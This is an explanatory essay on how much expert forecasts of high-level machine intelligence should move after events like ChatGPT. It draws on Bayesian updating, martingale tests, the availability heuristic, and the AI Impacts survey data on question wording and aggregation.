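# How Far Expert Forecasts Move After Striking Events, and What the Movement Means

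## What a forecast is and how much it should move

In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2060. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When a larger group answered nearly the same questions fourteen months later, the date was 2047. In the six years before 2022, it had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 survey and the next one.

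Governments and companies ask experts when a technology will arrive or how likely a disaster is, because something that has never happened leaves no record to count. After a striking event, the experts' combined answer has sometimes moved by years or by tens of percentage points within months. They may have learned something from the event, or it may simply have been on their minds when they answered the questionnaire. Telling these apart requires some idea of how far a good forecast should move. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer for some kinds of forecast and almost none for others.

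### Where the number comes from

An elicited forecast is a probability or a date that a person states when asked. Anyone with a forecasting model can rerun it to find out which input changed, but a person's answer alone doesn't show what it was based on.

An aggregate is a single figure that researchers make by combining many people's forecasts. Often it is the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to three points from each respondent, for example the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They then averaged the curves and took the year at which the average passed 50%, which was 2047. That year can fairly be called the median date, but it is the median of the averaged curve rather than the middle answer, so it depends on how widely each person spread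 their uncertainty as well as on where they centred it.

The HLMI surveys are a repeated cross-section, which means the researchers drew a fresh sample of people each time. In a panel, researchers survey the same people again, so they can see who changed their mind. A repeated cross-section can show that the second group gave an earlier date than the first, but readers have to infer whether any individuals changed their minds. Some surveys combine the two methods. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and added new ones.

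### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a person should revise a probability after learning something new. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a new observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

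Augenblick and Rabin (2019) work through a small case in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. A person gives a claim a 20% probability and is about to see a signal that is correct 80% of the time. If the signal favours the claim, its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds rise from 1/4 to 1 and the probability rises from 20% to 50%. If the signal goes against the claim, the ratio is 1/4, so the odds fall to 1/16 and the probability falls to 1/17, about 6%.

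So one piece of news can rightly add thirty percentage points. Whether a move is too large depends on the ratio. Someone who treats the signal as if it had come from two independent sources overreacts, squaring the ratio and landing on 80% or 1.5%. Someone who takes the square root of the ratio underreacts, landing on 33% or 11%.

In real cases, forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves. For example, they must judge how much more probable a chatbot as good as ChatGPT was in 2022 if HLMI was coming by 2047 than if it was not. Experts can disagree widely about that without making arithmetic mistakes, so it helps to have checks on a forecast that do not require knowing the right ratio.

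### Revisions nobody should be able to predict

The person at 20% should expect their forecast after the signal to be 20% on average. The claim has a 20% chance of being true, in which case the signal has an 80% chance of being favourable. It has an 80% chance of being false, in which case the signal has a 20% chance of being favourable. The total chance of a favourable signal is therefore 16% + 16% = 32%, which leaves a 68% chance of an unfavourable one. A favourable signal would move the forecast to 50%, and an unfavourable one would move it to 1/17, or about 6%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 1/17 = 16% + 4% = 20%.

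A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Beliefs Across Time*, a lecture by Denain and Steinhardt from a forecasting course, explains the property with a weekly forecast of rain on Friday. Suppose a forecaster says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday. For both forecasts to be right on average, it would have to rain on 80% of Fridays and also on only 20% of them, which is impossible. Suppose instead that the Tuesday forecast is 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the other half, depending on a television forecast. Then the Monday forecast has to be 50%, and even 55% would be wrong. If the forecaster expects new information to raise the probability on average, they should already have raised it.

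The overreactor in the earlier example breaks the rule. They start at 20%, with a 32% chance of going to 80% and a 68% chance of going to 1.5%, so on average they will end up near 27%. Anyone who knew their habits could have predicted this average rise. Revisions are a sign of irrationality if someone could have predicted them on average, but not just because they are large.

The rule applies only to the average revision, so a forecast can still be more likely to go down than up. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, the probability that it happens within a year is 21.5%. After one month without the event, the probability for the rest of the year is 19.9%, and it keeps falling until the event happens or the year ends. A prediction that next month's revision will be downward would therefore be right 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time the forecast rises to 100%,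 which on average exactly balances the small declines. A run of small steps in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is slow to update.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern that looks worse, in which people who are unworried about AI become much more worried as they try each impressive new model. He allows that this can make sense if they did not expect AI to improve so much so soon. If they did expect it, they should have felt some of that worry earlier.

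### Why a median date drifts

The martingale rule applies to the probability of a statement such as "HLMI by 2047", but not to a median date such as "the year by which HLMI is as likely as not". Many of the best-known technology forecasts are median dates.

Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gives HLMI about a 2.8% chance of arriving in each coming year. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 24 years, so the median date is 2047. If HLMI hasn't arrived a year later, the forecaster still gives 2.8% to each coming year, and the median becomes 2048. After ten years without HLMI, it is 2057. The median has moved one year later for every year that passed, even though the forecaster learned nothing surprising and made no error.

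The same person's probability for HLMI by 2047 stays the same on average from year to year, as it should. In the first year, it has a 2.8% chance of rising from 50% to 100% and otherwise falls to 48.5%, so the average is still 50%.

How much later a forecaster's median moves after an uneventful year depends on when they think HLMI is likely to arrive. If they think it is almost impossible before 2040 and likely soon after, uneventful years before 2040 will hardly change their median. But uneventful years alone never make a median earlier. Under a constant yearly chance of HLMI, one uneventful year would have moved the median from 2060 to 2061. It moved to 2047 instead, so other factors made it about fourteen years earlier.

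### Testing for excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin turn the martingale rule into a test that needs no knowledge of the evidence. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. For a rational forecaster the two must match in expectation:

expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in p(1−p)

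The simplest check is a 5% forecast that resolves at once. One time in twenty the event happens, and the forecast moves by 0.95, which squares to 0.9025. The other nineteen times it moves by 0.05, which squares to 0.0025. The expected movement is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to zero.

The rule also holds when the answer comes in stages. Someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast goes straight to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

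The proof uses the fact that when a forecast goes from p to q, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). The forecaster knows p in advance and q averages out to p, so the product averages out to zero. The product is positive when a forecast above 50% comes down or one below 50% goes up, so excess movement means that forecasts tend to move back towards 50%. Both overreaction and base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to what one believed before the latest news, produce this tendency. The test cannot detect a mistake in a step that starts from exactly 50%, since 2p−1 is then zero.

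The equality holds only on average, so the test needs many forecasts. A perfectly rational person who says 5% will see the event happen one time in twenty, and their squared revision will then be nineteen times the expected figure. If someone picks out that one forecast afterwards because it made the news, it will look like wild overreaction. A single forecast has to move very strangely before it is good evidence of irrationality. Denain and Steinhardt calculate that a well-calibrated forecaster has less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten times. Experts seldom revise a technology forecast even five times. A single forecast also can't fail the test by moving too little, because a rational forecaster who sees a long quiet stretch may reach near-certainty in tiny steps.

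If a thousand experts all revise their forecasts after the same event, their revisions are closer to one observation than to a thousand, and Augenblick and Rabin adjust their statistics for this. Their main data set covered 291 geopolitical events and 3,408 forecasters, whose forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty could account for. Careless answers also add to measured movement, since a person who types 60% one month and 65% the next for no reason is counted as having revised their forecast.

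It is even harder to tell whether a forecast of a date or quantity has moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could come from a rational person if we know only the sequence. A forecast that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 is bizarre when the outcome must be 0 or 1, but unremarkable when it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. We therefore cannot call a thirteen-year shift in a median date excessive unless we know how wide a range of dates the forecaster thought plausible.

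### Four things that can move an aggregate

A salient event is one that is vivid, recent and widely discussed, whatever its value as evidence. The worry about such events goes back to *Availability* (1973), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It is sensible most of the time, because common things are generally easier to recall, but other things also affect recall.

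In a well-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is much easier to think of words by their first letter. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

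One-off events can't be counted the way letters can. Tversky and Kahneman had no experiments on them but offered illustrations, which are closer to what expert forecasters do. A driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that an accident is more likely. A clinician remembers patients who attempted suicide better than equally depressed patients who did not. When no past case seems relevant, people make up a story that leads to the outcome and judge how likely the outcome is by how easily the story comes to mind. This shortcut can also lower estimates. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study in which flood-plain managers planned for nothing worse than the worst recent flood.

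How striking an event is and how strong it is as evidence are separate properties, though an event can be high in both. The overturned car is vivid, but its likelihood ratio for the claim that the road is dangerous is close to 1, since safe roads also have occasional crashes. A table of test results in an appendix may have a ratio of 10 and go unread. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, so experts may not always overreact to what they see.

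Evidence and salience both move an aggregate forecast by changing people's minds, but it can also move simply because different people answered. Suppose five forecasters say 20% and five say 40%, so the average is 30%. If two of the low forecasters are replaced by two who say 40%, the average rises to 34%. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, documented this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economic forecasters in the United States, and recommended following individuals instead of the average. The pool of respondents also changed in the HLMI surveys, which drew on authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023.

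The remaining cause is a change in the question's wording. In the 2023 survey, people asked to name a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year swing, even though the two groups were similar and answered in the same month.

Anyone with the questionnaires and the list of respondents can check whether the wording or the respondents changed. Separating the effect of evidence from that of salience is harder, because the same event brings both and they move forecasts in the same direction. Later forecasts help a little, because salience fades. A revision caused by salience should tend to reverse as the event recedes, while a revision caused by evidence should not reverse on average. A single reversal doesn't show that salience caused the original revision, since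 new evidence may have pointed the other way.

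## Surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

The dates 2060 and 2047 come from a series of surveys that Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts began in 2016. She emailed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a related survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019.

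| Fieldwork | Recruited from | Responses | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 survey closed and ten months before the 2023 survey opened. Only some respondents got the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): 259 in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. Most of the others got a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning that every occupation could be fully automated. The forecast date for FAOL moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, and then earlier in 2023, to 2116.

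The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened. Grace (2022) pointed out that HLMI was 45 years away in the first forecast and 37 years away in the second. If researchers had kept a constant yearly chance of HLMI, their date would have moved from 2061 to about 2067. The wait shrank by eight years in the six years to 2022, then by another thirteen, to 24 years, in the fourteen months to October 2023.

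The 2019 survey suggests that forecasts may have been less stable before ChatGPT than they appear. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes the 2019 question as asking when machines could do all or almost all current human tasks, which is slightly easier to satisfy. The new respondents gave much the same date as the 2016 group, but similar results from different samples can hide large changes in individual forecasts. The people re-contacted from 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. These are the only published HLMI forecasts in the series that follow the same people, and they moved in the opposite direction from those of the 2023 respondents.

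### Did different people answer in 2023?

Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers from the four venues added in 2023 gave different forecasts. About 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their HLMI date differed by a quarter of a year from that of people who had published only at the added venues. Excluding the second group would therefore move the 2047 date by about a month, so nearly all of the thirteen-year shift remains when the venues are matched.

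Where respondents studied makes more difference. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia predicted HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up roughly 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region the researchers could identify. Even if the 2022 group had included none of them, adding them in 2023 would explain only about four of the thirteen years.

Non-response is harder to rule out. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar worry about an excess of optimists. Either bias could distort a single year's forecast, but to produce the shift, it would have to have grown sharply between two surveys with response rates of 17% and 15%.

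ChatGPT could conceivably have changed who answered the survey by drawing in enthusiasts. But the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The researchers also looked up 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who responded as among those who did not, but most of the traits the researchers checked had no significant link to the predicted HLMI date.

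The HLMI question was also worded the same way in both years, although the order of the survey changed slightly. Even the half of the 2023 group who got the version of the question that produces later dates expected HLMI sooner than the 37 years forecast by the whole 2022 group. Most of the shift must therefore reflect a real change of opinion among AI researchers.

### Which forecasts moved

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. They asked about 32 of these tasks in both 2022 and 2023. The predicted date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier.

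The expected waits for the tasks and for HLMI shrank by broadly similar proportions. The tasks' dates moved one year earlier and HLMI's moved thirteen, but the tasks were much closer to begin with. About a year also passed between the surveys, so a date one year earlier means a wait about two years shorter. For a task five to ten years away, that is a reduction of 20% to 40%. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%.

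Individual tasks differed widely from the average. Grace and colleagues tested the change for each task among respondents who had named years, using a mean that leaves out the most extreme answers. The change was statistically significant for seven of the 32 tasks, and chance alone would produce one or two. The expected wait became shorter for all seven, five of which involve language. It fell by six years for writing a bestselling novel and by five years for giving good answers to questions with no settled answer. The other three language tasks were transcribing speech, translating speech in a new language and answering open-ended factual questions. The expected waits for folding laundry, assembling Lego and beating the best StarCraft players hardly changed.

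Forecasts for whole occupations differed in the same way. Respondents shortened their expected wait for the automation of AI research by about 22 years but did not change it for truck driving. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write essays and code but could not drive, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if respondents revised their forecasts based on what the new systems could do. It counts against general enthusiasm about AI as the explanation, since that would have shortened all the forecasts. Salience could also have produced the pattern, because a famous chatbot makes language and code the easiest examples to think of.

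Other answers changed little even though their subject was in the news. Two widely signed open letters about AI safety appeared in 2023, and governments began to debate regulation. The median probability that HLMI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, was still 5% in 2023, as it had been in 2016 and 2022, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys. On a direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. These figures suggest that vividness alone was not enough to raise the researchers' estimates of catastrophe. The median probability of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20% in all three surveys.

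The HLMI date itself is less reassuring, because it conflicts with the forecast for one of the tasks HLMI includes. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 group put HLMI 24 years away but put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but the group can't have built the HLMI date up from the tasks it includes. The date looks more like an overall impression, which a famous event could shift without any change in views about mathematics or robots.

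The early end of the forecast moved much less than the middle. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, a shift of two years, while the date for a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier. The 10% date was still later than the 2025 given in the 2016 survey. If using ChatGPT had convinced researchers that HLMI was imminent, they would have moved the 10% date more.

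### Forecasts compared with what happened

The HLMI forecasts can't be checked yet, but many of the task forecasts can. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians with the year AI first managed each task. He admits that choosing that year is hard and subjective. The table gives some of his results.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Year achieved |
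|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
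| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, their forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one miss, on beating the best human players at Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 group did much worse, despite having six more years of evidence. Nine of their tasks had been achieved when Alexander wrote in 2023, all sooner than forecast. For eight of the nine, the group had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

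That comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 group. The earliest date in their list was 2024, so in 2023 no forecast date had passed and none could yet have proved too early. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine successes, so those five are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones. Even so, a well-calibrated group forecasting 32 tasks should expect only about three to be achieved before their 10% dates, and eight already had been.

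The mistakes about the past are more damaging. AI had beaten top poker players in 2019 and written simple Python code in 2021, yet the 2022 group predicted these achievements for 2027 and 2025. Some respondents may have assumed the survey would not ask about something already done, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tests that excuse with the five tasks ChatGPT was about to achieve. Nobody could have thought those were trick questions, but the group still put them four to ten years away. Grace and colleagues had defined "feasible" as something a leading lab could do within a year if it chose, so the right answer for all five was that they were already feasible.

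To explain why later forecasters would do worse than earlier ones, Alexander suggests that respondents have no worked-out view of most tasks and choose a wait that sounds right for something of that difficulty. He compares this to Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. If a task is achieved in 2023, someone who said "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 was off by one year the first time and five years the second. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the six years expected if people reasoned entirely this way and the zero expected if they held to fixed dates.

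Some of that drift is justified. The 2016 group expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020, and it hadn't by then, so the date had to move. But the 2022 group also pushed back dates for poker and history essays, where AI had already succeeded or soon would. Even in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in wide use, the forecast dates were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

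All of these surveys are now out of date as forecasts. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems routinely by about 2045 and to solve a Millennium-type problem by about 2050. By the end of 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but HLMI had not been achieved.

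### Overreaction or catching up

The 2023 shift could be seen as an overreaction, since ChatGPT used methods that specialists already knew. Google had published its PaLM language model in April 2022, with results suggesting that larger models would keep improving. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their dates for general AI sharply that spring but hardly moved them for ChatGPT. AI researchers answered the 2022 survey two to four months after the PaLM paper and still said 2060. They moved to 2047 only after ChatGPT had become world-famous. If they were responding to its fame, their date should drift back as the novelty fades.

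The same sequence can also mean that the researchers had been slow to update. If good evidence was available by the summer of 2022 and they had not used it, then the 2060 forecast was a mistake that the later shift corrected. Their answers about poker and Python make this plausible, since people who don't know what AI can already do are unlikely to have taken full account of where it is heading. The 2023 survey also offers some support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered during their time in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years. A 24-year wait for HLMI is at least consistent with that figure, although one area reaching human level is not the same as HLMI.

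The next survey also fits better with researchers having updated too slowly than with their having overreacted. If they had overreacted, later surveys should tend to give later dates. AI Impacts has since released the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no HLMI date, but the subtitle suggests a further move earlier. New evidence also arrived between the two surveys, so a second move in the same direction would not prove that the first was too small. The record on narrower tasks is stronger evidence that the researchers had been slow. AI achieved eight of the 32 tasks before the dates by which the 2022 group had given it even a 10% chance of doing so, and the 2023 group then moved the average date only one year earlier.

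Underreaction is therefore the better explanation for the narrower tasks. It is also the more likely explanation for HLMI, but nobody can measure how far the HLMI date should have moved. Nobody can say how much of the shift ChatGPT caused either, because GPT-4 came out in the same fourteen months and brought both more evidence and more publicity.

An event's fame may still explain when forecasters revise. Alexander quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, then an employee of OpenAI, who noticed that people often revise their forecasts after rethinking the arguments, and tend to do this around "splashy events" because those events start conversations. Kokotajlo himself had not touched his forecast on one Metaculus question for two years before he returned to it in the spring of 2022. Someone who revises in this way may be using evidence that is years old, even though the revision follows the latest headline.

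## How question wording moves the answer

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years in the fourteen months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Within the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a gap more than five times as large between answers to a question about tasks and answers to one about occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, and all replied within the same three weeks, so no event separated the two sets of answers.

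### Tasks or occupations

The larger group read that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The smaller group read that full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when someone could build machines that meet the same standard in every occupation. Both definitions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

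| Survey | 50% date for HLMI (people asked) | 50% date for FAOL (people asked) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2136 (97) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

The 2016 date for FAOL comes from the journal version of the paper. The earlier preprint had 2138.

An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the forecast for it is 69 years later. Two random samples of one profession should not differ that much on what is nearly the same event.

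Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but list several candidates. Some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. The definition is easy to misread, especially when hurrying through a questionnaire. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which reviews these forecasts, describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question rules out a deployment requirement.

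Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Another of their answers counts against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare, management and the arts. Of these five, only healthcare involves much skilled manual work.

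The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. The FAOL group had just forecast automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation that would take even longer to automate. They could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations than for that one. The HLMI group had first forecast dates for a few narrow tasks from a list of 39, and respondents expected 33 of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. If people judge "every task" or "every occupation" by the examples that come to mind, as Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic suggests, the two groups were judging different things. This would also help explain why the HLMI date was earlier than the date for solving a Millennium-type mathematical problem, since few people in the HLMI group had been asked about that problem. If question order did have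 this effect, people who drew harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI, which could be checked in the survey data.

The remaining difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could explain much of the gap only if the FAOL group expected a disaster that would set research back by decades.

The two groups disagreed much less about how soon the change could come. In 2023, one group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and the other gave a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. Most of the 69-year gap comes from the later part of the forecast, where people have the least evidence.

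### Naming a year or naming a probability

The researchers also split respondents at random between two answer formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure was 50 years for the other questions. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

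The two formats produced very different answers, although someone with a settled view could describe the same forecast in either. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing. In the fixed-probabilities format, they were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. In the fixed-years format, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The chance of HLMI within 20 years was therefore 50% or 30%, depending on the format. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, HLMI was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other.

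The fixed-years format produced later dates in all three surveys, for other milestones as well as HLMI. In the 2023 survey, people who were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate dates for AI. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight, so 2047 is a compromise between groups whose answers differed by a factor of two. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from 1,147 people's forecasts of quantities with known answers, such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate on a given day. In one format, people divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, they named the values they thought the outcome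 had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 when they named values, but only at 0.26 when they named probabilities. Naming values was therefore better for identifying good forecasters. That does not make the forecasts more accurate, and Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats by different rules, so we cannot tell from their results which format to believe about HLMI. Some people also found naming values confusing and gave values in an impossible order. AI researchers made similar mistakes in the 2023 survey, where 196 of them gave probabilities that fell as more time passed. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

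### Turning three answers into one date

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. One person thought the event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

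The curves matter more when the date lies beyond the years people were asked about. FAOL was 93 years away in the 2023 forecast, but the fixed-years format stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was 10%, so the date depends on the shape of the curve after that point. A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so a person who gave 10% at 50 years and thought FAOL would probably never happen still counts as expecting it eventually. By Adamczewski's calculation, the original method gives an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843.

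Grace and colleagues then combine the curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If five experts give an event a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% chance of happening by some year, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. In the survey, the mean is higher for early years, when a few confident people pull it up, and the median is higher for late years, when a few doubters pull the mean down. For FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a combined forecast close to 50% matches few respondents' views.

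Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was therefore about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years.

Adamczewski's largest change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, arguing that both groups were asked about the same event. Together with his other choices, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. His median date is 26 years later than 2047, twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though he used no new answers. Almost all of the difference comes from the pooling, because his other changes hardly affect the median date for either question alone.

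One objection to pooling is that if people understood the two questions differently, the pooled date of 2073 does not correspond to any particular event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He argues for a single figure on the grounds that readers given two will choose one. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He would rather people quoted the years for a 20% and an 80% chance than any single date. He also shows that the experts disagree widely, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

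### How years exaggerate

Median dates also make a change of opinion look larger than probabilities do. Suppose forecasters give HLMI the same chance of arriving in every future year. If the median moves from 38 years away (2060, as forecast in 2022) to 24 years away (2047, as forecast in 2023), the yearly chance rises from 1.8% to 2.8%, and the chance of HLMI within ten years rises from about 17% to 25%.

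Described this way, the shift is eight percentage points. The odds rise from 1:5 to about 1:3, which a likelihood ratio of 1.7 would justify. The signal in Augenblick and Rabin's example had a ratio of 4. Experts could therefore have moved their median date by thirteen years without finding ChatGPT and GPT-4 very informative.

The effects of wording shrink as well when they are put on this scale, but they are still larger than the shift between surveys.

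| Comparison | Median waits | Illustrative chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 survey and 2023 survey | 38 and 24 years | 17% and 25% |
| HLMI in 2023, fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats | 34 and 17 years | 18% and 33% |
| 2023 survey, FAOL and HLMI | 93 and 24 years | 7% and 25% |

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, but it comes close to what respondents said about the next decade. It implies an 11% chance of HLMI by 2027, compared with 10% in the 2023 forecast. People in the fixed-years format gave HLMI an average chance of 18% within ten years, the same as in the table. The simplification fails for later years, putting an 80% chance of HLMI at about 2079, while the original method puts it at 2110.

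The 48-year fall in the FAOL date looks even less dramatic when converted to a probability. The chance of FAOL within ten years rises from about 5% to 7%.

### Percentages and odds

Wording can have a far larger effect on small probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and 80 experts. It also surveyed members of the public. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100, close to the experts' 6%.

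In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median chance of extinction fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than the earlier median. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

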